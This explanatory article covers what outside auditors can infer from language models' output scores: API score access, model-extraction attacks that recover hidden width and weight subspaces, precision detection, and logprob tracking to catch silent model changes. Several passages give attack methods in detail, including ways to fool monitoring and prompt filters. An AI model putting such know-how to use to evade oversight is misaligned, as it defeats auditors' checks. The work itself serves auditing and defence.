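# What external auditors can learn from a model's output scores alone

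## What are output scores, and what else might an auditor be given?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a number for how well each token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, would fit next. These numbers are the model's output scores. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats. Most users see only the picked tokens, but some companies also return part of the scores through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the company's servers.

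External auditors are people outside the developing company who examine a model for things such as dangerous abilities, bias, or signs that the company has quietly swapped one version for another. An auditor of a commercial model usually cannot inspect its internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, voluntary audits of the leading systems had mostly consisted of sending inputs and studying the outputs. Output scores give an auditor more information than text alone, but far less than access to the model itself. Their usefulness to an auditor depends on some fairly simple mathematics and on which companies will provide them.

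### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The network turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, transforms these through many layers, and ends with one final vector, whose length engineers call the hidden dimension. Multiplying that vector by a fixed matrix yields one raw number per vocabulary token. These raw numbers are the logits. A logit can have any size and either sign, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes it one:

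$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by e^100, so the probabilities don't change. The probabilities, and therefore the text, depend only on the differences between logits.

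APIs mostly return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. For the toy tokens they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps are still 1, because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant (here 2.41, the logarithm of 11.107). So an auditor who has every log-probability knows all the differences between logits, but not the constant.

Users can often set a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the first toy token's probability from 0.665 to 0.867, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.506. Log-probabilities are usually defined at a temperature of 1, so this setting affects which tokens the model generates but not the scores.

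Some measurements instead use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is a token's probability and 1 − p is the combined probability of all other tokens. Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. They show changes near certainty more clearly than log-probabilities do. When a token's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, its log-probability only moves from −0.0010 to −0.0001, while its log-odds rise from 6.9 to 9.2. The chance of some other token has fallen tenfold, which matters to an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour.

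### What an interface may return

"The API returns scores" can mean several different things, and the differences decide which methods will work.

- Some interfaces return only the score of the token that the sampler picked. If the first toy token comes out, the auditor sees −0.41 and cannot tell whether the remaining third of the probability sits on one rival or on thousands.
- Others return top-k scores, meaning those of the k most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, allows k up to 20. A token missing from the list still gets an upper bound, since it cannot be more likely than the lowest token on the list.
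- An interface could return the scores of the entire vocabulary. In practice auditors get this mainly by running a model themselves.
- Scoring a supplied text means that the auditor provides both a prompt and a continuation, and gets back the probability of each token in that continuation. The model generates nothing.
- Logit bias lets the user add a chosen number to a chosen token's logit before sampling. OpenAI's range runs from −100, which in effect bans a token, to 100, which in effect forces it.

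Logit bias returns no score by itself, but an auditor who sees only a short list of tokens can use it to bring hidden ones into view. Banning the first toy token, for example, would leave the other two with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Banning a word may require biasing more than one token. In a worked example, OpenAI bans the word "time" by setting two biases, one for the token with a leading space and one for the token without.

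Supplied-text scoring deserves a longer look because so many audits depend on it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, wanted to know whether AI agents lean on sources they have no permission to rely on. In their running example an email agent must send a contract to Alice, and its prompt contains a trusted directory entry along with an untrusted note naming another recipient. The agent may well write the right address anyway, in which case its text reveals nothing about the note's pull. So the researchers fixed the correct answer as a target string and scored it under different prompts:

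$$v = \sum_{t} \left[\log q_t - \log(1 - q_t)\right]$$

where q_t is the probability of the target's t-th token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. This is the sum of the tokens' log-odds. Adding a competing claim to the prompt cut the target's score by 2.079 on average if a label marked the claim as trusted, and still by 1.098 if the label marked it as untrusted. Swapping the label changed the agent's actual output in only 5.4% of cases. Most of the influence was visible in the scores and invisible in the text.

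(One should not read v as the log-odds of the whole string. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the string has probability 0.72 and log-odds of 0.94, while the sum of the token log-odds is 3.58. Liao and colleagues compare the same target across prompts, where this does no harm. Comparing a short target with a long one would be another matter.)

They could do all this because they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they reported results from a forced-choice question instead. OpenAI's chat interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, not for text the auditor supplies. An auditor can sometimes reconstruct the scores for supplied text by submitting the text before each token and looking for that token in the top-k list. This takes one request per token, and it works only if the interface accepts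 a partial answer as input and the token appears in the list.

### The ladder of access, and what lies beside it

We distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With text-only access, the auditor sends inputs and sees the generated text. With score access, the auditor also sees some or all of the output scores, but nothing inside the model. With weight access, the auditor can compute with the model's parameters, internal activations, and gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a parameter would change the output.

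The literature mostly uses colours instead, and it classifies scores inconsistently. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, and they put sampling probabilities under grey-box access, together with limited views of the network's interior. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also put log-probabilities and logits under grey-box. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a method that runs entirely on log-probabilities as black-box, which makes sense if the box is whatever stays on the company's server. The labels for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, differ too. Casper and colleagues call it white-box, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box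 as long as the auditor supplies only data and does not redefine the training objective. Readers therefore learn very little from a sentence such as "the auditors had grey-box access" without a list of what the auditors could see.

A table by Casper and colleagues lists what auditors can do at different levels of access to a model. With queries alone, they can use test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from other models, and automated searches that need no gradients. Access to probabilities adds one entry, attacks guided by those probabilities, for instance by keeping each change to a prompt that makes a forbidden answer more likely. Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning all require something close to weight access. The table understates what scores add, because it gives only one common example for the grey-box levels and omits uses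 such as checking whether a provider has altered its model, which Chauvin and colleagues do with scores.

Auditors may also be given what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes source code, training data, descriptions of methods, deployment details, the company's own test results, and technical help from its engineers. This is separate from the levels of access to the model, since an auditor can't try prompts on documents or learn from the weights how the company filtered its training data. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate factor, and point out that a company that can give evaluators only a short period could partly make up for it by providing log-probabilities, because scores give the same statistical precision from fewer samples.

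Text-only access also varies widely. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access a version of the model without harmlessness training, the model's raw written reasoning, and the option to switch off safety filters. Text from the version without harmlessness training is probably more useful than scores from the public product for some questions, such as what someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards.

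### One score against 100,000 samples

An auditor without scores has to estimate an answer's probability by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears. Suppose a model gives some harmful one-token answer with probability p = 0.001. After n independent samples, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing that to a tenth of p requires n = (1 − p)/(0.01p), or about 100,000 samples. Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. An auditor who stops at 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing the answer. An answer ten times rarer requires about ten times as many samples for the same relative precision.

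An auditor who estimates a probability by sampling pays for every sample. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the company's cheaper strong models, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With a 500-token prompt and 100-token answers, using 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 0.001 for one prompt would cost about $200, before discounts for repeated prompts or any charge for hidden reasoning. A single request that returned the log-probability, −6.91, would give the same figure.

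The substitution has limits, some of them severe. A token with probability 0.001 may fall outside the top 20, in which case the auditor learns only an upper bound on its probability. Scores also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. They attribute such variation to other users' requests that a server processes in the same batch, and to differences in hardware and software between servers. A change of 0.1 in a log-probability corresponds to a change of about 10% in the probability, so averaging several requests is safer than relying on one.

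A deeper limit is that each score applies to one token after one exact text. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one sentence, but a model can refuse or comply with a request in far too many different sentences to score them all. The auditor must therefore either sample or find a prompt that makes the model express the behaviour in a single token, such as yes or no. Models that write out reasoning before they answer complicate the second option, because the score of the final "yes" depends on the reasoning that came before it. The overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and estimating it takes samples, though fewer than counting how often the model answers "yes" would.

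Because scores are noisy, most audits end in a statistical test that ranks cases by how suspicious they look. Researchers commonly grade these tests by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases flagged against the share of false cases flagged as the flagging threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random true case ranks above a random false one. For example, if a test gives three altered models suspicion values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unaltered models 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it ranks the altered model higher in eight of the nine altered-unaltered pairs, so its AUC is 0.89. A test with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing, while a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

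A test with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. If it flags 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, and only one case in a hundred is true, more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

### Who returns scores at the end of 2026

The broadest count of endpoints that return log-probabilities comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who in 2025 queried all 813 on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8, and the other providers for the top 20. The 164 endpoints included every xAI model then available, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The 23% figure is about a year old, and it counts an obscure provider's small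 model the same as a flagship.

Scores are harder to get from the flagship models. OpenAI's general documentation still describes them as an ordinary option. The chat interface can return the top 20, and OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the newer Responses interface, lists log-probabilities among the extras a developer can request. But support depends on the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it stated that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperatures. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* says more generally that developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that an auditor can still get scores from those three, but only with reasoning switched off. The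 scores then describe a mode that may behave differently from the one customers use for hard problems. The guide does not list the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google offered log-probabilities for some Gemini models but later removed them from newer ones. It introduced them on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, and Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Requests for them that had worked on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro later began to fail, according to a developer's post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. Another user, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply confirmed that the change was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the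 older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange does not mention Gemini 4.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers send requests to its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the parameters for log-probabilities, top alternatives and logit bias as ignored, and the log-probability field in the response as always empty. An auditor's script that asks for scores will run without an error but collect none. The layer also allows only one answer per request, and on Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects any temperature below 1.

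An outside auditor with an ordinary account therefore gets only text from many frontier models, and has to negotiate for anything more. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can run one and read every logit. Liao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues both ran their controlled experiments on open-weight models.

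## What do scores reveal about how a model is built?

In 2024 two research groups independently showed how to work out a model's hidden dimension, or width, from its output scores. Companies had been keeping this number secret. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the findings, which is partly why scores are harder to get today. Both groups relied on the same fact about the last step of the model's calculation.

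### Why the scores give away the width

In symbols, the last step is

$$z = W g$$

where z is the list of logits, g is the final vector of h numbers, and W is the fixed matrix, with one row per vocabulary token and h columns. Only g changes from prompt to prompt. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same h columns, and the entries of g set the proportions. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 produces lists of 100,000 numbers that can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. In the terms of linear algebra, its outputs all lie in an h-dimensional subspace. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

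If a model with the three-token vocabulary from before has a width of 1, W is a single column, say (2, 1, 0), and g is a single number.

| g | Logits | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | 2, 0, −2 |
| −0.5 | −1, −0.5, 0 | −1.68, −1.18, −0.68 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

An auditor sees only the log-probabilities. Subtracting each row's average removes the unknown constant that separates them from the logits. Otherwise, the constant would add its own direction, and the measured width could be one too high. Every row in the last column is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the number of independent rows, known as the rank, is 1, and so is the width. Another prompt might give (7, 0, −7), but no prompt can give (1, 1, −2).

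In the toy model, the middle token's logit also always lies halfway between the other two, so that token can never be the single most likely one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that real models may have such tokens too, and that an auditor who knows the subspace can find them. Such a restriction is one of the few facts about a model's output that follow from the model's shape alone.

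In general, if the logits for n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n internal vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, because W has only h columns. With at least h prompts, the rank equals h unless W or H has rank below h.

### Finding the rank in rounded numbers

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. A naive count of independent rows would keep growing for as long as the auditor kept sending prompts. A standard technique called singular value decomposition solves this by splitting the data into independent directions and giving the size of each, called its singular value. Directions that come from W have far larger singular values than the tiny ones produced by rounding.

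In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sort the singular values by size and look for the largest ratio between one value and the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, there is no sharp drop as long as the auditor has fewer than 2,048 prompts. With slightly more, the drop appears almost exactly at 2,048. The method was off by at most 1 on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it found 757 instead of 768. The researchers traced this to the model itself, which in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions. Scores for any set of tokens larger than the model's width will normally do, so the auditor doesn't need the whole vocabulary.

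The same decomposition also recovers W, though only up to an unknown linear transformation. For any invertible h × h matrix M,

$$W g = (W M)(M^{-1} g).$$

A model with the matrix WM and correspondingly altered internal vectors would give exactly the same scores, so no amount of querying can distinguish it from the original. In the toy case, W = (2, 1, 0) with g = 1 gives the same scores as W = (20, 10, 0) with g = 0.1. To test their recovered matrix, Carlini and colleagues used the true weights to find the best-fitting transformation, then measured the remaining error. It was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LLaMA 65B, while a randomly initialised model would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻². An auditor without the true weights cannot do this fit, and so learns the subspace but none of the individual weights.

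The bottleneck applies to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar structure in longer text. They built matrices in which each row represents the beginning of a text, each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token, and each entry is that token's centred logit. Low-rank matrices approximated these well in a wide range of open models, although the single-token bottleneck does not force this, and the structure emerged early in pretraining. The researchers then expressed the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of rows for nonsense prompts, queried the model only with the nonsense prompts, and combined the resulting scores to generate a coherent continuation of the target. The model never received the target prompt during generation, so a filter that inspects prompts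 might miss it.

### Recovering the scores an API hides

To find a width of several thousand, an auditor needs scores for several thousand tokens after each prompt. In 2024 OpenAI's API returned five. Logit bias closed the gap. A large bias β moves a hidden token into the visible list, where the auditor can compare it with the token that was most likely to begin with. Finlayson and colleagues give the formula

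$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - \beta - \log p'_v + \log p_v$$

where i is the hidden token, v is the most likely token, and primes mark the values returned with the bias on.

Suppose an API shows only the top two of the three toy tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. Adding 5 to the third token's logit raises its log-probability to −0.066 and lowers the first token's to −3.066. Without the bias, the first token's log-probability was −0.408. The formula gives −0.066 − 5 + 3.066 − 0.408 = −2.408, or a probability of 0.090, which is correct for the third token even though the API would not show it without the bias.

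With top-k scores, each request reveals k − 1 new tokens, because the reference token takes up one place. A vocabulary of V tokens therefore takes V/(k − 1) requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the costs for a model resembling OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 4,096 and five scores per request:

| What the auditor uses | Requests per full list of scores | Price of mapping the subspace |
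|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, no log-probabilities | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Top 5, no reference token | 20,000 | $410 |
| Top 5, one reference token | 25,000 | $512 |
| Top 5, two reference tokens | 133,000 | $2,724 |

The version without a reference token needs the fewest requests but is badly affected by rounding errors. The version with two exists because OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical requests, as if several copies of the model were taking turns. The gap between the two reference tokens' scores shows which copy answered, and the estimate in the table is based on four copies. Once the auditor has mapped the subspace, about 4,096 scores determine all 100,000, so each later list takes only 800 requests.

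An auditor can recover scores from an API that returns only text, as long as it accepts a logit bias. The auditor raises a token's bias until that token becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the original top token's. For the third token in the toy example, the gap is 2. Carlini and colleagues searched for many tokens' gaps at once and recovered logits to about 18 bits of precision with 3.7 requests per logit. With the top five log-probabilities, they got 23 bits with a quarter of a request per logit. Text plus logit bias therefore gives an auditor access to scores, but takes roughly fifteen times as many requests.

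### What the 2024 measurements found

Security researchers call these methods attacks, because a thief would send the same queries as an auditor. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found that ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage a width of 2,048, neither of which had been public. A newer model, babbage-002, had a width of 1,536. Measuring the width cost about $1 for ada and $2 for babbage. Extracting their full matrices, up to the unknown transformation, cost $4 and $12.

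They also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked them not to publish the numbers. The researchers did not extract the matrices of these models, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 for the "instruct" version and $8,000 for the version numbered 1106. The paper's summary gives only the $2,000 figure, as the price for gpt-3.5-turbo.

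Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and published the result. From nearly 6,000 lists of scores, they found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have inflated the measurement. The upper limit of about 4,650 seems solid, but the guess is less certain, because babbage-002's width is not a power of two and 4,608 (nine times 512) lies inside the measured range.

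After the disclosure, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, such as refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the scores. OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface still lists logit bias and log-probabilities as options. But the formula works only if the bias affects the returned scores, and an auditor would have to test that for each model.

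Another of their suggested defences should worry auditors more, because a company could use it to make a model look wider than it is. The company appends random noise to the final internal vector and adds matching columns to W that are small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In a demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. A measured width is therefore weak evidence when a company wants to mislead auditors.

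### Numerical precision from 20 scores

Scores also contain traces of the number format the computer used for the logits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, BF16 and FP16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Models need fewer computing resources to run in shorter formats, but these formats are coarser. Between 1 and 2, for example, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128.

Log-probabilities hide this grid because the softmax subtracts a constant that does not lie on it. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) searches for the constant and undoes the subtraction. For example, if a format can hold only multiples of 0.25, logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.25 give log-probabilities of −0.4748, −1.2248 and −2.4748, none of which is a multiple of 0.25. Adding 2.7248 to each puts all three back on the grid. The search is short because BF16 has only 65,536 bit patterns. Each candidate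 for the first token's logit fixes the constant, which can then be checked against the other 19 scores.

One API call is enough to tell the four formats apart reliably. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and that Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32. The method needs several scores from the same step, so it fails if an API returns only the generated token's score. Adding a little random noise to the scores would also defeat it. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and a company could store the weights in 8 bits and still compute the last step in 32.

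### Estimating the width from one score at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an API that returns only the sampled token's score and offers no logit bias. Its method, NightVision, has to fill a matrix with scores for the same tokens after many different prompts, even though the auditor can't choose which tokens come out. The researchers therefore used strings of five random characters from sources such as Braille, Hebrew and emoji, because no next token is clearly the most likely after such prompts. At a temperature of 2, up to a million samples per prompt return scores for a large part of the vocabulary. The researchers did this for 20,000 prompts, then discarded the prompts and tokens with the most missing scores until the matrix had no gaps.

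The singular values of this grid decline smoothly, without the sharp drop that Carlini and colleagues could rely on, so NightVision looks for a bend in the curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. On 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Many of the models share a few standard widths, which makes such matches easier to get by guessing. Answering 2,048 every time would have been exactly right for eleven models, though off by about 41% on average.

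Some of the large errors probably come from too little data. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, but the program searched for the bend only between 1,655 and 3,077 because even the maximum budget had not revealed enough of the spectrum.

NightVision also estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters, but for these it needs response times. When a prompt is long, the time T until the first token appears is roughly

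$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 h + \alpha$$

where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt. The researchers found α and β from models whose dimensions they knew, timed the target model on prompts of different lengths, and solved for L. Given the correct width, the layer count and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. The Qwen 3.5 models did not fit the common formula, since some of their layers use a kind of attention whose cost does not grow with the square of the length. All the timings came from servers under the researchers' control. A commercial service adds other customers' traffic and hardware that the auditor knows nothing about.

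NightVision needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as an attack that uses logit bias. At GPT-6.1 Sol's input price, the median budget of 4 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost about $800,000. Ellis and colleagues also mention a text-only alternative by Bojie Li, which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall.

### Copying the whole model

Researchers can recover every parameter of some small networks from their outputs. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, which causes a bend. A single unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) bends at x = 0.5, which reveals the ratio between its weight and its constant term. An attacker finds bends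 by checking where f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) differs from 2f(x), where f is the network's output and ε is a small step. The attacker uses the bends to work out the first layer's weights, then removes that layer's effect and starts on the next.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. Its attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and sees raw outputs computed with 64-bit numbers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the architecture. Its attacker guesses a layer's width, starting from 1, and looks for signs that the guess is right. For instance, once the guess is too large, the recovered weights of the next layer end in a run of zeros. The largest network in the paper's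 main results classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 64 units. Extracting it took about 8 million queries and 44 minutes with the faster of the paper's two methods.

More detailed outputs make extraction easier. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) recovered more accurate weights, without extra queries, by using the network's entire list of outputs instead of a single number. Still, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports extracting networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units from predicted labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

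None of this carries over easily to language models, because an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny ε, and transformers contain attention and normalisation steps that ReLU networks lack. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong overcame the second obstacle in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extracting a complete transformer block with about a million parameters. Even in BF16, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. But they fed the block arbitrary continuous vectors, read its raw output vector and knew its architecture. A language model's API provides none of these things, and the model has dozens of such blocks.

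The practical way to copy a language model is distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Scores help because each request returns many probabilities instead of a single sampled token. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a close imitation of any model whose scores have the low-rank structure described above, if it can query the full scores. With samples of text alone, the task is probably intractable in the worst case. In a small demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned to write readable but clumsy children's stories. However, the proof requires the low-rank approximation to improve quickly as the rank grows. In the open model they measured, the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000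 times as large.

An auditor could train an imitation of the model and study its weights, but the findings might not hold for the original. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) saw a small version of this problem in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Their reconstructed networks' predictions closely matched the originals' even when the method had recovered the signs of the weights less accurately.

### What width and precision tell an auditor

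Width and precision are mainly useful for checking what a company says about its product. If the width changes overnight, the company has replaced the model, even if the name stays the same. The subspace also differs between models, so it can help identify one. A switch from FP32 to BF16 logits suggests the company has changed how it runs the model, possibly to save money. Auditors can make these checks without the company's cooperation, although providers cite the same leaks as a security reason to withhold scores.

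A model's width is a poor guide to its size. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that a model with a width of 4,096 probably has around 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Two of the models that Ellis and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have a width of 2,048, but the first has 1.5 billion parameters and the second has 30.5 billion.

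Neither number describes how a model behaves. Qwen3-30B-A3B and its "Instruct" version have the same width, depth, vocabulary and number of experts. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop refusing them, without changing its dimensions or number format. An auditor with the weights could read the width from a configuration file, but would still not learn from it what the model does.

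## Can scores show which model is being served and whether it has changed?

Retraining, compression and most other alterations do not change a model's width, so an auditor has to compare the scores themselves to detect them. The right comparison depends on the question. An auditor can check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current answers with its past ones. Checking whether it serves the advertised model requires a trusted copy of that model or the developer's official API. Checking whether its model descends from a known one requires the supposed ancestor, and sometimes the ancestor's training data. A test for change should detect further training on a single example, while a test for descent should still identify the parent after billions of tokens of further training.

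Users sometimes get something other than what they expect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on X three times with altered system prompts, the hidden instructions placed before a user's message. A regulator who assesses a model once has to assume that the API keeps serving the same model afterwards.

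### Has the endpoint changed?

The cheapest test for change is logprob tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works as follows.

1. The auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one output token with its top-k scores. The auditor repeats this N times, for example once an hour.
2. Later, the auditor collects a second batch of N replies in the same way.
3. If a token appears in some replies but not in others, the auditor fills each gap with its upper bound, the lowest score in that reply.
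4. The auditor averages each token's log-probability within each batch, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages these differences over all n tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. To find out whether S is large, the auditor pools the 2N replies, splits them at random into two new batches many times, and recomputes S for each split. The share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

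The last step accounts for random variation between identical requests. Suppose a token's log-probability is −0.40, −0.41 and −0.42 in three requests before a suspected change, and −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in three requests after it. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to split the six numbers into a "before" batch and an "after" batch of three each. Only the real split and the same split with the batches swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.1. With ten equally well separated requests in each batch, it would be 2 in 184,756. If the scores had fluctuated by 0.2 from one request to the next, many random splits would have produced a gap of 0.10, and the test would not have detected a change.

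To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text: model equality testing, which checks for differences between two sets of sampled answers, and tracking a model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions over time.

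| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Logprob tracking is about 1,000 times cheaper than model equality testing and more than 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions. Its lead in AUC over the algebra questions is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but it is much better at catching small changes. It detected a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 deleted, while reaching the same AUC took deleting one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. A prompt as uninformative as "x" is enough because fine-tuning shifts nearly all of a model's weights, so answers to unrelated prompts shift too. Using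 33-token prompts instead raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

Changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, were hard to detect with all three methods. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider that makes light adjustments with LoRA could therefore go undetected.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. None occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities shifting by a factor of about 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A single step of fine-tuning would almost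 certainly not have met these thresholds, so the count includes only large changes. No provider has confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

An auditor who tracks logprobs cannot tell whether a change comes from a new model or a new graphics card. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same but their tokens changed, probably because of a harmless tokenizer update. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it from the old model, or make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

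### Detecting change without scores

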